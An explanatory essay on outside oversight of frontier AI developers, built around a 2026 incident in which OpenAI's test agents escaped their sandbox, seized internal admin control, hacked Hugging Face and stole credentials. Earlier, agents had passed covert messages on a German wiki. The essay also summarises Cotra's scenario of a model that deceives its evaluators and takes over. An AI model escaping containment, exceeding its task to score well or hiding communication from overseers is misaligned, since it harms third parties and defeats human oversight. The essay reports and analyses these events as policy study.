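# Outside pressure on frontier AI developers to attend to existential risk

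## What outside oversight means, and what one 2026 breach showed

Outside oversight of an AI developer means that people the company does not employ or control examine or constrain it. Regulators, courts and independent testers can do this, and voters and investors can apply less formal pressure. A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and several of their leaders have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe or end human life. For years, it was a mostly hypothetical question whether outsiders could get these companies to weigh that danger in their decisions. It became less so in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

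Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards so the test would show their full ability. The models worked as agents, which could use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. They ran in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to have no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began reaching the internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, in an effort to score well on the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which became a commercial product, also took part.

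Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On July 16, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, that it did not know which model powered the system, and that it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about odd activity on its internal network. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the company's agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that the attacker had taken them. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI went about a week without knowing what its agents had done. For five days, the public knew about the attack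 but not whose agents had carried it out.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the discovery. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had found the anomalous activity. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as claiming to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face. The technical report is consistent with both accounts. OpenAI's tool raised the alert, but OpenAI saw no connection to Hugging Face until the two companies compared information.

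### Who had a duty or a power to act

No outside body had anything to act on until July 16, because only OpenAI had the early signs of trouble, which went back to May. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 1, created one channel through which OpenAI might have reported them. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. That duty covers what a company has chosen to assess and does not require it to report strange events as they occur.

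Between July 16 and July 20, law enforcement had a report but no suspect. Once OpenAI had made the connection, a second part of SB 53 might have applied, which gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". That requirement did not apply, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this to two limits: the duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. At a hearing on August 10, an official of the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Even a mandatory report would not have informed the public, because the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, exempts such reports from California's public records law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company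 had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

The European Union had a broader duty. Article 55 of its AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty dated from August 2025, but the EU's AI Office gained the power to supervise compliance only on August 2, 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "We learned of it from a corporate blog." It is also unclear how far the duty reached. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, it applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible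 was a prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol may be harder to exclude on the same ground.

American officials did have general powers that predate AI law. By August 4 the attorneys general of 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general issued a subpoena in September and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, filed a lawsuit in November. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation and on agreed terms. All of this came after the harm, and none of it relied on a rule written for AI agents that escape a test.

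### Frontier developers, catastrophic risk and existential risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use computing power and revenue as stand-ins. Under SB 53, a developer that crosses only the computing threshold has light duties. A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue has the full set, which includes publishing a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them.

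Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) quotes SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model could contribute to one event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must occur in specified ways, such as through help with biological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's evasion of its developer's control. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly available and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Guidance from European officials sets no casualty threshold for the four systemic risks it names, which are biological attack, loss of control, offensive cyber operations and large-scale manipulation.

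Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With about eight billion people alive, extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as California's threshold of 50 for catastrophic risk. Legislators have good reasons to set the threshold low, most obviously that nobody could enforce a rule after humanity was extinct. A company that guards against a loss of control that kills 50 people is probably also doing some of what it would take to prevent a worse one. But a developer can satisfy a law about catastrophic risk without asking whether its plans could end in extinction.

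The Hugging Face breach fell below even the lower threshold. Nobody died, and nobody has shown damage near $1 billion. People who worry about extinction care about the breach because a company lost control of its models, which did harm nobody had ordered while the company wasn't watching closely enough to notice. Current and former OpenAI employees, quoted by the California Attorney General, have warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Thresholds based on deaths and dollars will tend to miss early evidence of that danger, because the early cases do little damage.

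### Four things oversight needs

An outsider needs four things to change what a developer does. The first is *information* about what the company has built, how it behaves, and what has gone wrong. The second is a *standard* for telling acceptable conduct from unacceptable. The third is *authority*, the right to demand answers or changes that the company cannot simply refuse. The fourth is a *consequence* that hurts the company if it falls short.

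Each of these failed in 2026, information most obviously. For two months that spring, other OpenAI agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. It was outside researchers who found them, which is a problem for any system that relies on the developer to notice and report. In November, California alleged that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claim.

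SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, so one that honestly describes a poor method can comply. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission, which lacked authority until August, can seek up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers can be fined only for breaking a duty, and California's emergency office had found that the reporting duty did not apply.

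The table sets out what each form of outside pressure supplies when it works as its designers intend.

| Form of pressure | Information | Standard | Authority | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: developers must publish or report | Yes, but only what the developer notices and reports | Rarely; the developer usually writes its own | Limited to demanding the report | Penalty for not reporting, or for reporting falsely |
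| Audit: an outside body checks claims and practices | Yes, and independently checked | Yes, if someone has written one | Only where law or contract compels access | None directly; a bad result can prompt others to act |
| Liability: those harmed, or the state, can sue | Yes, but mostly after harm, through the courts | Yes, but judges settle it case by case | Yes, a court's | Damages, penalties or a court order |
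| Supervision: officials have continuing powers | Yes, on demand | Yes, and officials can revise it | Yes | Fines and orders |
| Licensing: no training or release without approval | Yes, as a condition of approval | Yes | Yes, in advance | Refusal or loss of the licence |
| Voters | No; they depend on what others reveal | Only a rough one | Indirect, through elected officials | Officials lose office; new laws follow |
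| Employees | Yes, from the inside | Their own judgement | Little | Resignation, refusal to work, public warning |
| Investors | Some, beyond what the public sees | Mostly a financial one | Sometimes, through votes or board seats | Dearer capital, or none |

Employees are a borderline case because the company pays them, but they can tell outsiders what they know. Supervision and licensing are the only rows in the table without a gap, but the table shows only how they are designed. The unit in the EU's AI Office that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff when its powers took effect. A licence that covered only the release of models would not have applied to the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

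A single bill can also combine several kinds of pressure. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess the risk of catastrophic harm, undergo annual outside audits, and have a way to shut a model down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July breach. He may be right, but he has a stake in the bill as its author, and his claim can't be tested because the bill never became law.

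### Salience

Even if an outsider has all four, what happens inside the company still matters. A useful idea here is salience, which is how much a risk weighs in someone's attention and decisions, as distinct from how large the risk is. A firm can know of a danger, publish papers on it and employ people to study it, and still make each week's decisions as though the danger did not exist.

OpenAI's own chronology gives an example. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down, blocked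 the weaknesses it had found and restarted its cyber tests on July 7, a day before the agents got out again. OpenAI concedes that the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" at the time to the leaders responsible for detection and response.

The company as a whole knew that AI models could carry out cyberattacks, and was running the test to find out how well. But on June 27 nobody there treated that knowledge as reason enough to stop the run. This is understandable for three reasons. Halting a run is certain to set back one's own team immediately, while the harm from letting it continue is uncertain and would mostly fall on strangers. One group knew about the messages, while another was in charge of incidents. And agents told to hack routinely set off security alarms, which makes a real alarm look like a routine one. This last point is also the best defence of the staff on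 duty, whose decision may have looked better that day than it does in hindsight. OpenAI itself says that some of the signals could have prompted an earlier response only "with the benefit of hindsight".

After July 21, OpenAI announced strict new controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and pauses in training followed. It had learned new facts by then, but it had known since July 5 that its agents could seize control of internal systems. It now also faced a victim, the public and officials who were asking questions. Outside pressure often works this way, turning a distant and uncertain harm into an immediate problem that managers must deal with, so it can matter even when outsiders know less about the technology than the company does.

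The attention an incident brings tends to stay on that incident, though. In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation, a real change of position for a company that had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 before it became law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted a model's behaviour to count as an incident only if it could get past another organisation's defences and expose that organisation's confidential data. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach but would probably not cover the agents on the German wiki, which stole nothing.

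## Why developers may proceed with little oversight

A company will sometimes take a risk that most people would want it to avoid. Economists usually explain this by saying that the company collects the gains while other people bear most of the losses. This explanation can apply to frontier AI even if no one at a developer is reckless or dishonest. It depends on who would get hurt, how much a company can lose, what its rivals are doing, and how much officials know.

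### Harm to outsiders

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that AI development could impose excessive externalities on society, and that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not every author endorsed every claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

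Developers do pay for some of the harm they cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Developers work hard to stop chatbots from "hallucinating", or presenting inventions as fact, because the firm that fixed this would win a lot of business. Third parties can't apply the same pressure because they have no business to take elsewhere. One of Trout's examples of a large third-party accident is a model that copies itself out of a test and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout published the paper in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

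Competition can even raise spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The competing firms generally spent more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The supplier could spend too little, because it did not receive the full value of the safety it paid for. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position. But Tsoy was considering toxic output, misuse and misinformation, so his result is weak evidence about extinction risk.

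### A company can lose only what it has

Even if a court held a developer responsible for all the harm it caused, the court could not collect more than the company had. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot afford to compensate its victims in full, and such a firm has less reason to be careful than one that can.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a catastrophe would wipe it out and cost society $50 trillion. The chance of that catastrophe is 0.3% a year, and a safeguard costing $5 billion a year would cut it to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.2 percentage points is worth $2 billion a year to the firm, based on the $1 trillion it stands to lose, and $100 billion a year to society. The firm would therefore decline to buy the safeguard, even though the benefit to society is twenty times the cost. Making the firm liable for the full $50 trillion would not change its decision,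 because it would still have only $1 trillion to lose.

Now suppose a regulator can fine the firm $8 billion for leaving the safeguard out. Whether this works depends on how likely the regulator is to notice. It also depends on competition, since the firm may lose business to rivals if the safeguard delays its product. In the last row below, the firm expects to lose $3 billion this way.

| Situation | Cost of the safeguard to the firm | Expected loss the firm avoids | Firm's decision |
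|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | $5 billion | $2 billion | Declines |
| $8 billion fine, 50% chance of detection | $5 billion | $6 billion | Buys |
| $8 billion fine, 30% chance of detection | $5 billion | $4.4 billion | Declines |
| $8 billion fine, 50% chance of detection, $3 billion lost to a rival | $8 billion | $6 billion | Declines |

With the rival, the firm buys the safeguard only if the regulator has more than a 75% chance of catching the omission, up from 37.5% without the rival. Most of the $3 billion goes to the rival, so it isn't a loss to society. If the rival had to buy the same safeguard, the firm would avoid most of that cost too.

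Trout doubts that the cap on losses is decisive, though the example makes it look that way. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay for $20 billion of damage, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Some startups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI. He concluded that other distortions mattered more, which surprised him because his earlier work had treated the cap as the most important. He also guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover a major accident.

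That is an intuition, and the answer depends on the size of the disaster. The cap affects only weaker companies in a $20 billion disaster, but every company in the world in a $50 trillion one. Even so, a bigger firm has more to lose, and the hypothetical developer would buy the safeguard without a fine if it were worth more than $2.5 trillion. Most proposals to get around the cap involve compulsory insurance or changes to liability law.

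Taxpayers may also absorb part of the loss. After a disaster, governments pay for the emergency response and may rescue a company they consider vital. A company that expects this help has less to fear. Trout briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that such help was quite limited, though the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services. He adds that a disaster bad enough to provoke a crackdown is less likely to end in a bailout.

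### Rivals

If one company delays a release to do more testing, less cautious competitors can take its customers. A startup may risk more than lost sales. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. A company that spends so much more than it earns needs to keep its investors' confidence. It can easily put off thinking about a rare catastrophe when falling behind is a more visible threat.

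*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. The variable *e*, called enmity, is how much a team minds losing, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

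If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, and everyone chooses complete safety.

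More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a larger *µ* means more, because talent then matters more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
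| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The result on information was unexpected. A leader has a reason to drop precautions only if it can see a rival close behind. The result on the number of teams has an exception, because adding teams makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is high enough. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

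The model leaves out a lot. It has each team choose once, so nobody can slow down after a warning. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that no outsider can step in. I would be especially careful about using it to argue against disclosure.

 

The information in the earlier model is about how capable each team is, whereas disclosure laws mostly cover precautions and accidents. Even for information about capability, a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh suggests the opposite effect. In that model, cited in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, two firms find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden.

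Gan's own model covers how fast three labs move from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, but each lab considers only its own loss. Each also has a better chance at a commercial prize if it gets there early. When the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

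The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the pull of the prize so that the labs in his model would race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs are racing, but it is useful for exploring why they would. Impatience and the uncounted harm to rivals fall far short of explaining the assumed speed, so the prize has to explain the rest. Removing the contest for the prize first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces, and it averages 65% over both orders. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average is 44%.

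Gan chose the common rule to maximise the labs' joint payoff, excluding losses to the rest of the world. So the labs themselves would do better at the slower pace, but none of them can get there alone, because if one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and does not limit speed. In the model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the risk from 75% to 53.6%, which is still far above the figure for the common rule.

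### What outsiders know, and how slowly rules change

The fine in the invented example stopped working when the chance of detection fell from 50% to 30%. Real regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point out that developers may misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or may prefer not to find out. A company that never runs a test has no bad result to report. Even an honest developer will miss some problems, because a model can behave in so many ways. In November, California's attorney general said the full scope of OpenAI's incidents was still unknown because the company had not answered his office's "detailed questions", the Los Angeles Times reported.

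Rules also tend to arrive after the capabilities that make them necessary. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and users have often discovered what a model can do only after its release. Legislators must either guess what to prohibit or wait and write the rule late. A law that identifies powerful models by the computing power used to train them will also become outdated, missing some of them once developers can use better data and algorithms to get the same performance with less computing.

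Trout connects this to the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time the harm is clear. Governments can also be slow to act. In Europe, the power to enforce a reporting duty comes a year after the duty itself. In Gan's 18-month scenario, half of the progress and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months. Real progress may be much slower, but if it isn't, a government that waits for clear evidence could easily miss its chance to act.

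### What governments want

Governments that depend on revenue from AI companies also have a reason to go easy on them. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, and that half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn a multibillion-dollar state deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI despite this incentive.

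National governments also worry about other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that safety measures may slow a country's own AI development, which makes them less attractive if other countries aren't taking comparable measures. Governments are in a similar position to the labs in Gan's model, except that no government can impose a common rule on all the others. Companies can add to the pressure by trying to win over their regulators or by lobbying for a weak national law to displace stronger state ones.

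### No precedent

People usually learn to manage a hazard by studying accidents. The AI industry had not yet had a major accident when Trout wrote, and the Hugging Face breach of 2026 killed nobody. Developers get plenty of practice with common errors and almost none with catastrophes. People also tend to underrate a danger when they can't easily recall an example of it.

A good safety record is weak evidence that a safeguard is unnecessary. In the invented example, the firm has about a 97% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years without the safeguard, and about a 99% chance with it. After ten years without a catastrophe, managers who had declined the safeguard would probably feel vindicated. The problem is worse with extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the first case.

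In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a developer might go wrong in these conditions. Her fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, rewarding it when human evaluators like its results. Magma works hard on everyday safety, training Alex not to lie, break the law or offend anyone and fixing each fault it finds, but it takes only the most obvious precautions against a takeover by the AI.

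Alex learns how its training works, including the blind spots of the people who evaluate it. Deceiving them sometimes earns it a higher reward, so the training encourages deception that they don't catch, and Alex passes every safety test. Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research. As the copies transform science and technology, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and seizing control becomes the best way for Alex to get what it wants.

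Cotra argued that a takeover was more likely than not if three assumptions held: companies race ahead, this kind of training keeps producing more capable models, and safety efforts stay as basic as those of Magma, the company in her story. She did not claim that the first or third assumption was true, and she said the exact story was very unlikely. The story is best read as a statement of the worry. It supports the incentive argument because Magma fixes the faults that would drive customers away but neglects the one that wouldn't until it is too late. Large developers in 2026 do more than Magma, at least according to the safety frameworks that California requires.

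### Would developers risk their own lives?

An obvious objection is that developers already have all the reason they need to prevent extinction, since an AI that killed everyone would kill the company's owners and staff along with their families. Unlike factory owners who live upwind of their own smoke, they could not move away from the harm.

Employees sometimes do insist on safeguards. If a safeguard removed a 10-percentage-point chance of catastrophe, it would be worth $100 billion to the hypothetical firm in money alone, and the staff would presumably demand it. With smaller risks, the employees' concern for their own lives may not be enough to justify the expense. Suppose a $5 billion safeguard would remove a 0.2-point chance of catastrophe, and each of the firm's 5,000 employees would pay $20,000 a year to avoid that chance of dying. Their combined $100 million would raise the safeguard's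 value to the firm from $2 billion to $2.1 billion, still less than half its cost. The increase is small because it counts only the employees' own lives, and almost everyone who would die works elsewhere.

Optimism weakens the motive further. Trout notes that startup founders tend to be unusually confident and tolerant of risk, and that investors reward them for it. Competition also selects for optimism. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, and the leader in a race to build powerful AI may likewise be the company that most underestimated the danger. Even if ten well-meaning companies each judge separately whether a system is safe to release, one bad judgement is enough for a dangerous system to be released.

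But some leaders are not especially optimistic. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Anthropic has kept building frontier models, so ignorance of the danger can't be the whole explanation. Rivalry may be a better one, because stopping protects a developer's life only if it makes the disaster less likely, and it may not if a rival carries on.

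The race models support this, since they already assume that a disaster harms the developers. In the 2013 model, a disaster is the worst outcome for a team, and teams still cut corners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise studies a race in which the catastrophe harms every competitor equally. It also cites Growiec and Prettner, who found that higher existential risk makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing it.

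*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on people who played a simple race game in which the unsafe option was faster and paid better but carried a private risk. They often chose it, even when the maximum private risk was 0.9. A game can't reproduce the fear of death, so this is only weak evidence about how executives would behave, but it suggests that bearing a risk personally isn't always enough to make people careful when they are competing.

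Self-preservation should restrain developers most when the danger is large and obvious, and when they can slow down without handing the lead to someone they trust less. It is a weak restraint when each developer thinks the others are more dangerous. If two chief executives each think their own AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the other's has a 20% chance, each can conclude that the best way to stay alive is to win the race. They can't both be right about who is more dangerous, but each can act on that belief without checking it.

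## The case for letting developers police themselves

Someone can accept that developers undervalue harm to strangers and still want them to police themselves, because officials know less about AI than developers do and react more slowly. The Trump administration and some company leaders take roughly this position, though other leaders have asked for binding rules.

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else. It has the training records and the staff who built the models, and it can test versions no outsider has seen. Only OpenAI had the early signs of the Hugging Face breach, and an inspector who visited in June would have had to ask OpenAI where to look.

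Developers also need to keep their customers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." His point applies well to loss of control. A bank that buys AI agents wants them to stay within the limits it sets, and an agent that breaks out of a test to attack a stranger may ignore a customer's limits too. A developer that fixes this fault for its customers also protects strangers. But customers press developers to fix only the faults they can see, as in Cotra's story of Magma. Executives and employees also share the danger, which gives them a reason to be careful, though rivalry weakens it.

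Voluntary rules can also change faster than statutes. The duty to report incidents in SB 53, California's 2025 law, did not cover the Hugging Face breach, partly because it excludes safety evaluations. Ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, six companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, and to keep them from hacking other systems. California would have to amend SB 53 to close the same gap. But the companies' promise is much vaguer than a statute, which is partly why they could agree on it so quickly.

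A binding rule written early may also lock in the wrong practice. Suppose a legislature in 2023 had required every chatbot to pass a written test about weapons. Developers would still be running that test in 2026, when a more pressing worry is what agents do with software tools and hours to work. Some of the staff running it might otherwise be designing a better test.

The administration puts more weight on cost and competition. In a June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House criticises "onerous regulations" and the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that results from differing state laws. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, favours regulating AI sector by sector. Under that approach, health officials might oversee medical AI,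 for example. But a prototype that escapes from a test belongs to no obvious sector, so its developer might still be the only one watching it.

Trump also seems to see less danger than several company leaders do. In September he called warnings about AI a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). If he is right, self-policing needs to achieve much less.

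### Rohin Shah's argument

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more careful argument for trusting developers when he spoke to the research group AI Impacts in August 2019. *Conversation with Rohin Shah* gives his "extremely rough" guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if "current longtermists" did nothing more about it. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future, and many of them worked on this risk.

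Rohin Shah expected AI to improve gradually. If it does, systems should fail in small ways before they can fail in ways that kill everyone. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* quotes him as presuming that developers would learn from the small failures, and "not just hack around it and fix it and redeploy it". He also thought AI systems would become easier to interpret as they grew more powerful, a view that Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, found unusual.

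One objection is that companies often release products with known faults, such as bias against some groups of users. Someone who agrees with Shah can answer that companies tolerate those faults because the product still seems worth having. It would no longer seem worth having if a fault threatened everyone's life, provided that people recognised the fault in time.

The 90% figure covers one route to extinction and leaves out others, such as a person using AI to make a weapon. It also assumes no further help from one group of people, which is different from assuming that governments do nothing. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 10% risk amounts to about 800 million expected deaths.

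The events of 2026 partly fit Shah's argument. AI agents failed without killing anyone, and OpenAI responded with stricter controls and pauses in training. But OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on July 7 after blocking only the weaknesses it had found, which looks a lot like the kind of workaround Shah hoped developers would avoid. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

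Shah's expectation about interpretability is also in doubt. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press in a report carried by WPXI that it was "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". This is one person's opinion, and she has a policy to promote. But if she is right, developers may miss some of the small failures that Shah expected them to learn from.

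Shah later joined Google DeepMind. In an interview there, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he stressed that knowing how to make AI safe isn't enough, because managers must also choose the right methods and know how to apply them.

### How developers police themselves

Developers police themselves mostly through safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a set of conditional promises about dangerous capabilities. The developer first chooses capability thresholds, which are the abilities that would make a model need stronger safeguards. Examples might include guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended networks without help.

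It then tests its models against the thresholds. Cheap tests, such as question sets and automated hacking exercises, can show whether a model needs closer study. More expensive tests may involve specialists trying to extract dangerous help, or a comparison of how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers often turn off a model's usual safeguards for this, as OpenAI did in July.

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to apply the safeguards it promised. These can include filters that block dangerous requests, stronger protection against theft of the model, and access limited to vetted customers. For the risk of losing control of a model, they might include closer monitoring and limits on what AI agents can access. A framework can also commit the developer to delaying a release or pausing training until the safeguards are ready.

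Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the point where novices can complete 50% of the steps of a harmless task that resembles making a pathogen. Because tests can miss some of a model's ability, the developer decides to act at 35%. Novices complete 15% of the steps with an internet search and 40% with the new model. The developer therefore adds filters and has specialists try to get around them. It releases the model only once novices using the specialists' best tricks do little better than 15%.

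The developer chose the task, the specialists and every number in this example. It can tighten the standard quickly if a new danger appears, which is the advantage supporters of self-policing have in mind, but it can also loosen the standard in the week a disappointing result comes in. Because California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, an outsider may at least notice the change.

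Companies can also set standards together. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body meant to promote safe development. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or other sanctions. Meta and xAI were not founding members, so any standard it set did not cover those two rivals.

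Joint commitments can bring in more companies, usually with a government's encouragement. Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In November 2026, Canada, France and several other governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" along with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed.

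### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint commitment of 2026, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", came out of a White House meeting on September 29. Trump has ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and Huang. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI according to most accounts, though the Associated Press lists Sam Altman instead. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

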